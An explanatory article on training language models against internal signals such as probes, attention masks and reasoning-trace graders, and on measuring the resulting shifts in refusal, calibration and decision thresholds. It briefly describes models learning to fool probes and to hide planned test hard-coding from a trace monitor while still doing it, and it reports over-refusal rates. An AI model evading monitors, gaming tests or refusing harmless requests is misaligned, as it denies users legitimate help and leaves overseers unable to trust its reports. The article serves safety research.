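# How training on a model's internals changes its outputs: side effects on calibration, refusals and decision thresholds

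## What it means to train on a model's internals

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers mostly train the model on its outputs, by giving it good answers to imitate or by rewarding answers that people or programs judge to be good. An internal objective is a training loss or reward that developers compute at least partly from something inside the network or from the reasoning the model writes before its final answer.

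Developers might train on a model's internals to make it more honest. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, point out that it is very hard to tell from outputs alone whether a model is answering truthfully, while a classifier that reads the network's internal state can detect dishonesty with high accuracy. A developer with such a classifier can train the model until the classifier no longer detects dishonesty. The resulting model may well be more honest, but it may also refuse more requests, sound more confident than its accuracy warrants, or answer yes on weaker evidence. Side effects are changes like these in output behavior that the training objective did not target.

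### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A programmer trying to stop a stuck program might type the prompt "How do I kill a Python process?" The software puts any standing instructions in front of the prompt and splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then replaces each token with an index number, and each index number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). From then on, the network works only with these lists, or vectors.

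The vectors pass through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small model and 96 or more in a large one. Each layer has two main components. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Each component adds its result to the vector it received, so every token has a running sum across the layers, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, and most work on internal objectives takes its activations from the residual stream.

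Attention itself is a weighted average. For a token *i* and each token *j* up to and including it, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the computation as

$$\alpha_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The query $q_i$ comes from the vector of the current token, and the key $k_j$ and value $v_j$ come from the vector of token *j*; $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key. The softmax function turns the scores into the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. At the word "process", the weights might fall mostly on "kill" and "Python", and the activation there would represent stopping a program. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own attention weights.

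After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the Python question, "To" and "You" might get high probabilities and "Sorry" a low one. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the response.

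"Weight" has two meanings here. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Attention weights are activations, since the network computes them anew for every prompt. An internal objective scores activations, but it can change them only by changing the parameters.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. The trace is ordinary output, generated token by token like the answer. It counts as internal because the user wanted the answer, and the network computes each token of that answer from all the preceding text, including the trace.

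### The objective and its four attachment points

A loss is a single number that should fall as the model improves. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Most internal objectives are versions of one formula:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta\right)$$

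Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the answer, and $\lambda$ scales the internal term. The last term, the KL anchor, penalizes differences between the trained model's output probabilities $p_\theta$ and those of a reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the same model before this round of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

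In practice, training objectives often leave out a term. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses an internal loss and a KL anchor but no task loss. The anchor is computed on a fixed pool of benign instruction-following exchanges, which is a common kind of choice. It limits how much the model's outputs change on similar text, but it doesn't directly limit changes on prompts unlike anything in the pool, such as a harmless request that looks dangerous.

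The internal term can push attention weights toward a chosen pattern, which is called attention supervision. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to label posts as normal, offensive or hateful. For part of their data, people had marked the words that justified the label. The task loss was the usual classification loss. The internal loss was the mean squared difference between one head's attention weight on each word and a target of one for marked words and zero for the rest. It applied only to offensive or hateful posts with marked words.

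A representation loss acts directly on the activations, moving them toward or away from chosen vectors or regions without a trained probe. To reroute harmful processing, for example, the developer records the activations that the original model produces on harmful text and penalizes the trained model for producing activations that point in the same direction. On harmless text, the loss instead penalizes any distance between the trained model's activations and the original's.

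A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as toxicity or dishonesty, from activations. Researchers first built probes to learn what a finished network represents, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how the same tools later became safety monitors. Wehner and Fritz turned one into a loss. Their probe, a logistic regression on activations from layer 20 of a small Gemma model, gives the probability $p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ that a text is toxic, and they fine-tuned the model on

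$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss and $h$ is the average activation. The gradient runs back through the probe into the model while the probe's own numbers stay put, which makes it a frozen probe. A developer who keeps updating the probe on the model's new activations is using a refitted probe.

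Reasoning traces are text, so a loss or reward on them can be computed without access to the network's internals. Suppose a coding model earns a point when its program passes the tests. The tests still score the program in the same way, but a second model reads the trace and takes the point away if it finds a plan to hard-code the expected results.

### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and on-policy reinforcement learning

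The same internal signal can have quite different effects depending on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with finished responses, and the model learns to predict each response token by token. The loss is $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Because the developer supplies the responses, SFT can push the model toward text it would rarely have written itself. An attention, representation or probe loss is easy to add to this loss, because the network already computes the activations when it processes the training text.

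Preference optimization works from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Its best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the problem of maximizing a reward under a KL penalty. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

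where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from zero to one. The reference model sits inside the formula, so DPO carries an implicit KL constraint without a separate anchor term. Only the gap between the two responses enters the loss, which means the loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one drops further. An internal signal can come in before any of this starts: Wehner and Fritz, in another experiment, had the model write five responses to each prompt and let a probe pick the winner and the loser.

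In on-policy reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses during training, and each response receives a reward. The loss is $-A\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, where the advantage $A$ is the response's reward minus the average reward of responses to the same prompt. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Developers often add an anchor by subtracting $\beta\left(\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ from the reward. This is also a KL penalty, but the two distributions are swapped and the average is taken over the trained model's own text.

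In RL, the reward is a number, so a probe or a trace grader can supply it without any gradient passing through the grader. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda distinguishes adding a probe score to the loss from adding it to the reward. The gradient gives the exact direction that lowers the score when it is in the loss, whereas the model has to find responses that lower it by chance when it is in the reward. Nanda leaves open how much harder a probe is to evade when its score is in the reward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* combines the two approaches with an objective that scores text the current model has just written, as RL does, but sends gradients through the probe.

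### Why side effects happen

A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training on one task affects others even when the loss depends only on the model's answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. SFT improved performance on the new task but substantially lowered the benchmark scores, while RL achieved similar gains and left those scores nearly unchanged. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much performance on other tasks fell. It explained 96 percent of the variation in a toy image problem and 71 percent in the language models.

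That is a good reason to use a KL anchor, but not to rely on it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets, and some runs with larger KL lost less performance. Average KL can also miss changes on rare prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is a borderline request, the model can change how it handles every such request while barely changing the average.

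A loss on the activations at layer 20 can, by itself, change only the weights that feed into layer 20. The later layers keep their weights but receive different vectors, which they still use to compute refusals, confidence and the choice between yes and no. The internal loss doesn't measure how these outputs change. In practice, only the task loss and the anchor measure the output, each on its own data.

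The internal loss also leaves most of the answer unspecified. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* says that a probe objective "does not specify what a good response should look like". Llama 3 8B, one of the models in that work, has activations with 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe at one layer constrains one direction in that space and leaves the other 4,095 free, so a huge range of internal states satisfies the loss. Some lead to a polite refusal, some to a useful answer and some to nonsense. One trained model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, interpreting "bomb" as slang for delicious.

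Training on internals is also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A probe that tracks dishonesty well on ordinary text may stop tracking it once training rewards a low reading, because the model can lower the reading and stay dishonest. Similarly, the model can attend to the marked words while basing its decision on something else, or stop mentioning the hard-coded tests in its trace while still hard-coding them.

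An internal objective can still work. Nanda argues that all training, including training on output rewards, optimizes a proxy for the behavior developers want, and that gradient descent tends to take the easiest route available. A probe therefore only has to be harder to fool than the wanted behavior is to learn. Developers have to test whether that holds for a particular model and loss by checking the model's outputs.

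### Calibration, refusal and the decision threshold

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance. A model's confidence may be a figure it states or one that a researcher computes from its output probabilities. Training can worsen calibration without changing accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model could give the same answers after training, but its confidence in some of them could rise from 75 to 95 percent.

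Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one, as when a model declines to help with the Python process because of the word "kill". A model can also fail in the opposite way, by no longer openly refusing harmful requests. It might comply, change the subject (as with the fajitas), or produce text with nothing usable in it. A count of phrases like "I can't help with that" would show the same drop in refusals in all three cases, though only compliance gives the user anything dangerous.

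The decision threshold is the level of evidence at which a model switches from one answer to the other. Training can shift this threshold without improving the model's ability to tell the two cases apart. For example, a hate-speech classifier with a lower threshold for flagging posts can catch more hateful posts but also flag more harmless ones. Its overall accuracy may hardly change, since the extra correct flags offset the extra false alarms.

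Refusal often involves a threshold as well. A model that turns down the Python question may have lost the distinction between stopping a program and hurting someone, or it may still represent the distinction but refuse at a lower level of suspected harm. The user sees the same refusal in both cases, but the two problems need different fixes.

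## Measuring what changed in the outputs

A developer can't tell from a refusal rate alone why a model turned down the Python question. The developer also needs to know how often the model refuses harmful requests, and has to measure both rates on the same prompts before and after training. Using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments, the developer can then calculate from the two rates how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses.

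### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests produce more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve with the same spread, the sensitivity d' is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of that spread. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages, in the same units.

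Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. If the midpoint is at zero, the harmful requests average d'/2 and the harmless ones −d'/2. The share of each curve above the threshold is then

$$H=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right),\qquad F=\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Writing $z$ for the inverse of $\Phi$ and solving gives

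$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

A negative c means that the model refuses on weaker evidence than the midpoint.

If a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones, z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −1.28, so its sensitivity d' is 2.56 and its criterion c is 0. If training raises those refusal rates to 97 and 30 percent, z(H) becomes 1.88 and z(F) becomes −0.52, so d' falls to about 2.41 and c to about −0.68. The model now refuses more readily but is slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who tested only harmful requests would miss this and report a safer model. With its threshold back at the midpoint, the trained model would refuse about 88.5 percent of the harmful requests and 11.5 percent of the harmless ones.

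With 100 prompts in each set, the drop of 0.16 in sensitivity (d') could easily be chance. If we treat the two tests as independent, the standard error is about 0.37 for the change in d' and 0.19 for the change in the criterion (c), so the shift in the criterion is clear.

If the model refuses every harmful prompt or no harmless ones, z is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoid this by computing each rate as (r + 0.5)/(n + 1), for r refusals out of n prompts. The corrected z depends on the number of prompts. A model that refuses 100 of 100 gets 2.58, and one that refuses 1,000 of 1,000 gets 3.29.

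The two curves may also have different spreads, and then a pure threshold shift would change d' as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a check that doesn't assume bell curves. They count the prompts that switch from answered to refused (a) and from refused to answered (b), and compute log((a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5)) separately for harmful and harmless requests. If the result is positive for both sets, the model has become more likely to refuse both kinds of request.

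The same arithmetic works for any two-way decision. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) were 0.65 and 0.64, but one model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

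### Reversing the question

On yes-or-no questions, a bias toward the word "No" can be mistaken for a high threshold. A model might answer "No" because the evidence falls short of its threshold for "Yes", or because it tends to output "No" whatever the question.

Dong and colleagues separated the two with questions about household tools. In one, a room is dangerously wet and someone uses a humidifier, and the model has to say whether that is a wise choice. A rule scores the evidence from −3 to +3 by how many steps closer to normal the tool brings the room. The humidifier scores −2 here and +2 in a very dry room. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

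$$P(\text{Yes})=\sigma\big(a(\Delta U-\tau)\big)$$

where $\Delta U$ is the evidence score. The slope $a$ plays the role of sensitivity. The criterion $\tau$ is the score at which the model says Yes half the time. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could pin down, 18 said Yes less often than the evidence warranted.

The researchers then asked 16 models the reverse question, for example whether using the tool is a mistake, so that "No" now meant acting. After recoding, the original wording gives $\tau_d+b$ and the reversed one gives $\tau_d-b$, where $\tau_d$ is the true threshold and $b$ is a preference for the word "No". For example, a model that scores +3.5 on the original wording and −2.5 on the reversed one has a true threshold of 0.5 and a preference of 3. In four of the 16 models, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for "No", with $b$ between 3 and 4 and $\tau_d$ within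 one unit of zero. The other twelve remained cautious after the researchers corrected for it.

Dong and colleagues also showed that training on a signal taken from activations can move the criterion with little change in sensitivity. They computed the average difference between a model's activations when it answered Yes and when it answered No. Steering the model, by adding this vector to its activations as it ran, made it more likely to act. They then trained the unsteered model to match the output probabilities of its steered copy. In Qwen3-8B, $\tau$ fell from +2.33 to −2.11, while accuracy rose only from 60 to 64 percent. None of the four models they trained showed a significant change in sensitivity.

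Reversing the question reversed most of that shift, so the shift was largely a new preference for "Yes". That preference did not explain all of it, because on two tests without a yes-or-no answer, the trained models still moved further toward acting than models that had learned only to favor "Yes".

### Harmful and harmless look-alikes

Zhang and colleagues point out that with only one set of requests, a change in sensitivity looks the same as a change in threshold. A test therefore needs both harmful and harmless requests, and the harmless set has to resemble the harmful one in topic and wording. If the harmful prompts are about weapons and the harmless ones about cooking, a model can separate them by vocabulary, and its d' could stay high even if training made it refuse every prompt with the word "kill".

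One way to build such pairs is to keep the topic and change what the user asks the model to do. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs a request for a factual explanation of an event or institution with a request to advocate or persuade. It also puts alarming words into harmless settings, such as "shoot" in a competitive game or "morphine" in academic chemistry.

Harmless prompts can also be too easy. If a model refuses almost none of them, the test leaves little room to detect an improvement. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refuse prompts with openly protective wording, such as requests to explain security measures. Its harmless prompts instead share sensitive keywords with their harmful partners and use ambiguous, educational or narrative framing, and models refuse about 18 to 20 percent of them. Older public test sets have the same problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests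 and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refused 0.4 to 2.8 percent of the prompts in XSTest, a standard over-refusal set, but 15.2 to 45.2 percent of those in the newer FalseReject.

### Grading refusals by kind

H and F depend on what counts as a refusal, and training can change the form of a refusal as well as its frequency. At least four kinds of unhelpful reply need separate counts:

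| Kind of reply | What the user gets | What a search for refusal phrases usually records |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | A statement that the model won't help | Refusal |
| Soft refusal | A change of subject, or a discussion of risks and laws | No refusal |
| Apparent compliance | A cooperative tone with nothing usable in it | No refusal |
| Broken text | Repetition or nonsense | No refusal |

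*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes apparent compliance as general, non-actionable information that creates an "illusion of compliance". An edit to a model's internals can turn one kind of refusal into another. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), Gemma-2-9B explicitly refused all 20 harmful prompts before a component of its activations was removed, and 15 afterward. Of the other five replies, three became soft refusals and two became something else. The test used only 20 harmful prompts, so these changes rest on a few replies.

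Counting refusal phrases overstates the refusal rate for some models and understates it for others. In the Door-in-the-Face comparison, the phrase count gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 percent, against 20.9 percent from a judge model that read the replies, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which words its refusals conversationally, the phrase count gave 7.0 percent and the judge 11.5 percent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore grade each reply by the content it provides, regardless of whether it says it will refuse or comply.

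A judge model needs firm rules for what counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts any reply with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the requested information follows. *Refusal Steering* (2025) doesn't count a minor warning as a refusal if the reply gives substantial information. An internal objective that only taught a model to add minor warnings would therefore raise its refusal rate under the first rubric but not under the second.

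The judge in *INSEP* (2026) answers three yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it directly attempts the request. A separate classifier scores harm. Together, these results are enough to sort replies into the four kinds. Checking for broken text first, as in *Residual Paving* (2026), helps because nonsense can contain a refusal phrase. A coherent reply that refuses is an explicit refusal, and one that neither refuses nor attempts the request is a soft refusal. If a reply seems to attempt a harmful request but the classifier finds no usable harm, the reply is apparent compliance.

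To calculate H and F, a developer can count explicit and soft refusals together, as Zhang and colleagues do, or explicit refusals alone, as Gupta and Tanwisuth do. Either rule works if it stays the same throughout, but values of c from the two rules aren't comparable. Broken text needs its own column, because counting it as refusal could make a model appear safer when it is only producing more broken text.

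A judge model's labels need more checking by hand when the categories are finer. Zhang and colleagues found that two judge models agreed on 95.3 percent of replies when the only labels were refused and answered. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge sorted replies into six kinds and matched a human rater on only 72 of 105. Most of the disagreements were over replies that offered safe help.

The test conditions also have to stay fixed. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Average c rose from 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal to 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and c rose in every model. Average d' varied proportionally much less. A developer who edited the system prompt between the two tests could therefore mistake the effect of the edit for an effect of training.

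Sampling settings also affect the measurements. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 cut the share of replies that opened with a standard refusal phrase from 72.5 to 47.3 percent, while softer forms became more common. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that even at temperature zero, 5 to 12 percent of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance across repeated runs, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Sampling each prompt several times is safer.

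In deployed systems, a separate classifier may block a request before the model replies, and training the model can change only the model's own refusals. On one over-refusal set in the Door-in-the-Face comparison, the classifier blocked 17.4 percent of prompts to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, for example from 70 to 80 percent. In each bin, the researcher compares average confidence with the share of right answers, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

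$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 75 percent confidence and gets 75 right. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.1875 (0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75²). After training, it gives the same 100 answers with 95 percent confidence. Accuracy is still 75 percent, but the ECE rises to 0.20 and the Brier score to 0.2275.

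Two models can also have the same ECE but different Brier scores. Another model might be 95 percent sure of half its answers and 55 percent sure of the rest, and be right at those rates. Its accuracy is also 75 percent and its ECE is also 0, but its Brier score is only 0.1475, because its confidence helps identify the wrong answers. A developer should report both scores. If the Brier score worsens while ECE stays flat, the model's confidence has become less informative or its accuracy has fallen.

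### How far ordinary post-training moves these numbers

To interpret a shift after training on internals, the developer needs to know how far ordinary training would have moved the same numbers. Post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, often makes models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percent, ECE by 13.1 percent and the Brier score by 6.5 percent. Putting the questions into the chat format added another 2.74 percent to ECE, so the format also has to stay the same across tests. One likely cause of the overconfidence, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards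 confident guessing.

The direction is less predictable when developers fine-tune a model for a particular task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers six models fine-tuned on translation, question answering or mathematics, with twelve ways of computing confidence. Confidence became a worse guide to quality in 112 of the 216 combinations and a better one in 104. The measure was the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if discarding the least confident answers first removes the worst ones first, and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random. The ratio fell by up to 0.290 from one pass through the training data to the next, so a developer who tests a single checkpoint could find a gain or a loss depending partly on when training stopped. The ratio depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so the uniform rise from 75 to 95 percent in the earlier example would not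 affect it.

Refusal rates can also fall when training doesn't target the model's internals. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell from 0.72 to 0.15 after ordinary sequential fine-tuning on question answering, summarization and code. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in every case tested.

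Decision thresholds can move a long way while accuracy barely changes. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) trained two models to label factual claims as supported or refuted. After 200,000 correctly labeled examples, balanced accuracy rose from 0.554 to 0.564 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.559 to 0.592 in Mistral-7B. But Llama's acceptance of false claims rose from 56 to 79 percent, while Mistral's fell from 81 to 42 percent. With acceptance as the positive answer, these figures imply that the decision criterion c went from about −0.29 to −1.08 in Llama and from −1.16 to −0.03 in Mistral. Sensitivity, d', stayed between roughly 0.3 and 0.6 in both models.

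None of this shows whether training changed what a model represents or only how it turns that into an answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined both in six base models and their post-trained versions. The models read German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries, and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one. Laubrock scored each text by the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, calculated the AUROC from these scores, and converted it to d' as √2 · z(AUROC). This d' doesn't depend on the decision threshold, and it can be negative if a model ranks the texts the wrong way round.

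Probes separated the human and AI texts well, with a median d' of 1.35 on the chats and 3.70 on the summaries, but the models' own answers were often near or below chance. Post-training lowered the d' of the answers by 0.34 on average (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.56), with declines in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average decline held across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three, so results from one model and one prompt could have been misleading.

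Post-training also changed how the models used background information. Laubrock told them that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20 to 80 percent should shift an ideal judge's log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models' log-odds shifted by 6 to 51 percent of that amount. After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Part of this increase reflects more extreme probabilities in general, since the post-trained models' log-odds also varied more from text to text.

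Post-training can also improve answers. On negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes distinguished true from false perfectly in all six base models. Yet the answers of one of those models, Apertus, had a d' of −0.88, which post-training raised to the maximum of 4.54. Developers who train with an internal objective would therefore benefit from measuring the d' of a probe as well as the d' of the answers. A drop only in the answers' d' suggests that the model still has the information but no longer uses it properly.

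Laubrock also excluded a model from the main comparisons if it put less than 30 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers. Any test based on answer probabilities needs a safeguard like this, and De Lima and colleagues' results suggest why. After 100,000 examples, Mistral gave "SUPPORTS" an average probability of 0.046 on false claims but accepted about three quarters of them. Most of its probability had probably moved to text that was neither label.

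### Matched controls

Since ordinary training can cause shifts this large, a comparison of the model before and after can't show that an internal objective caused a side effect. That takes further training runs, called matched controls, which differ from the main run only in the internal objective. Invented results for the earlier refusal example show how to read them:

| Run | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
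| Before training | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Zero weight on the internal loss | 92% | 14% | 2.49 | −0.16 |
| Output-only loss, equal data and KL | 94% | 17% | 2.51 | −0.30 |
| Internal loss with shuffled targets | 96% | 26% | 2.39 | −0.55 |
| Internal loss with the real targets | 97% | 30% | 2.41 | −0.68 |

The zero-weight run sets λ to zero and keeps the data, the number of steps and the KL anchor. Here it moves c by −0.16, so the internal loss accounts for at most the remaining −0.52. The control also has to match the main run in scale, because a smaller one can make ordinary training look harmless. Laubrock fine-tuned a base model on 2 percent of the conversations from its official post-training, using a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The answers stayed close to the base model's, although the official training had clearly lowered d' on two of the three kinds of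 text.

Training on shuffled targets keeps the form and strength of the internal loss but removes the information in the targets. The developer might give each example the attention pattern of another, fit the probe to randomly reordered labels, or replace a chosen vector with a random one of the same length. In the invented results, the shuffled run reproduces most of the increase in refusals, so most of the increase came from disturbing the activations at all, and the real signal added little.

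De Lima and colleagues tried to make Llama more accepting of false claims written in an authoritative style by weakening the training signal on those claims. The average probability that the model gave to "SUPPORTS" on false claims rose by 0.053, but it rose by 0.109 when they instead weakened the signal on the same number of randomly chosen false claims. The targeted change raised the probability by 0.047 to 0.056 for every style of claim they tested, which looks more like a general shift in the threshold than the localized effect they describe.

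Dong and colleagues used shuffled labels to check an apparent improvement. Training on the correct labels for the tool questions raised accuracy on similar questions by 17 to 24 points, while training on shuffled labels lowered it. On outside benchmarks, however, training on the correct labels changed d' and c no more than training on shuffled ones did.

Neither control shows whether an ordinary loss on the answers would have had the same side effect. To test that, the developer needs to train a second model toward the same behavior on the same data, using a loss on the outputs only. The developer should compare the two runs at checkpoints with equal KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the same prompts, because a run that moves further from the starting model will usually change more outputs. In the table, the output-only run moves c by −0.30 at equal KL, less than half as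 far as the internal objective moves it.

Each of these runs needs several random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. Laubrock trained three copies of a model on randomly labeled authorship judgments, and their criteria ranged from −1.10 to +2.33. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports a case where the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, with the same data and settings. An error bar computed by resampling the test prompts leaves out this variation. A developer should therefore report d' and c for each seed, and check that the gap between the main run and its controls is larger than the spread among seeds.

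## Supervising attention

The hate-speech classifier from Eilertsen and colleagues, described earlier, learns to attend to the words that people marked as the reason for a label. This method, called Supervised Rational Attention, is meant to make the classifier rely on the same evidence as those people did, and not on the mere mention of a particular group. The researchers trained the classifier with eleven weights on the attention loss, including zero as a matched control.

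### The loss and its best reachable pattern

The classifier uses BERT, a small transformer that processes a whole post at once and doesn't generate text. It computes the label from the final activation of a classification token placed before the post. BERT has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and the attention loss applies to just one head.

Let $a_i$ be this head's attention weight from the classification token to token $i$. The mask value $r_i$ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who marked anything in the post marked that token, and 0 otherwise. For a post with $n$ tokens and label $y$, the total loss is

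$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[y>0]\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-r_i)^2$$

with $\alpha=10$ in the main experiment. The factor $\mathbf{1}[y>0]$ switches the attention loss off for normal posts, whose label is 0.

The attention weights sum to 1, but a mask with $k$ marked words sums to $k$, so the head can match the mask only if people marked a single word. Expanding the square shows what the loss favors instead:

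$$\sum_i (a_i-r_i)^2=\sum_i a_i^2-2m+k$$

where $m$ is the share of attention on the marked words. The loss falls when more attention goes to marked words, and also when the head spreads its attention more evenly. It is lowest when each marked word gets exactly $1/k$ and every other word gets nothing.

In a post of 20 tokens with five marked words, the best pattern gives each marked word 0.2. The sum is then 3.2, compared with 4.55 if the head attends evenly to the whole post. An attention loss that levels off well above zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed.

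*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) divides the mask by $k$ so that it also sums to 1. This leaves the best pattern unchanged but alters how the loss treats imperfect ones. With the raw mask, a head that puts all its attention on one of the five marked words has a loss of 4.0, which is lower than the loss for even attention. With the normalized mask, its loss is 0.8, much higher than the 0.15 for even attention. The raw mask thus tolerates a head that finds one marked word and ignores the rest. The results of Eilertsen and colleagues fit this: about 94 percent of the tokens their trained head picked out were marked, but it picked out only 58 percent of the marked tokens.

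A single head's attention is easy to change. Without the attention loss, the correlation between the head's attention and the marked words was −0.08. Giving that loss a weight of only 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.48, and a weight of 10 raised it to 0.62.

### Errors on posts about identity groups

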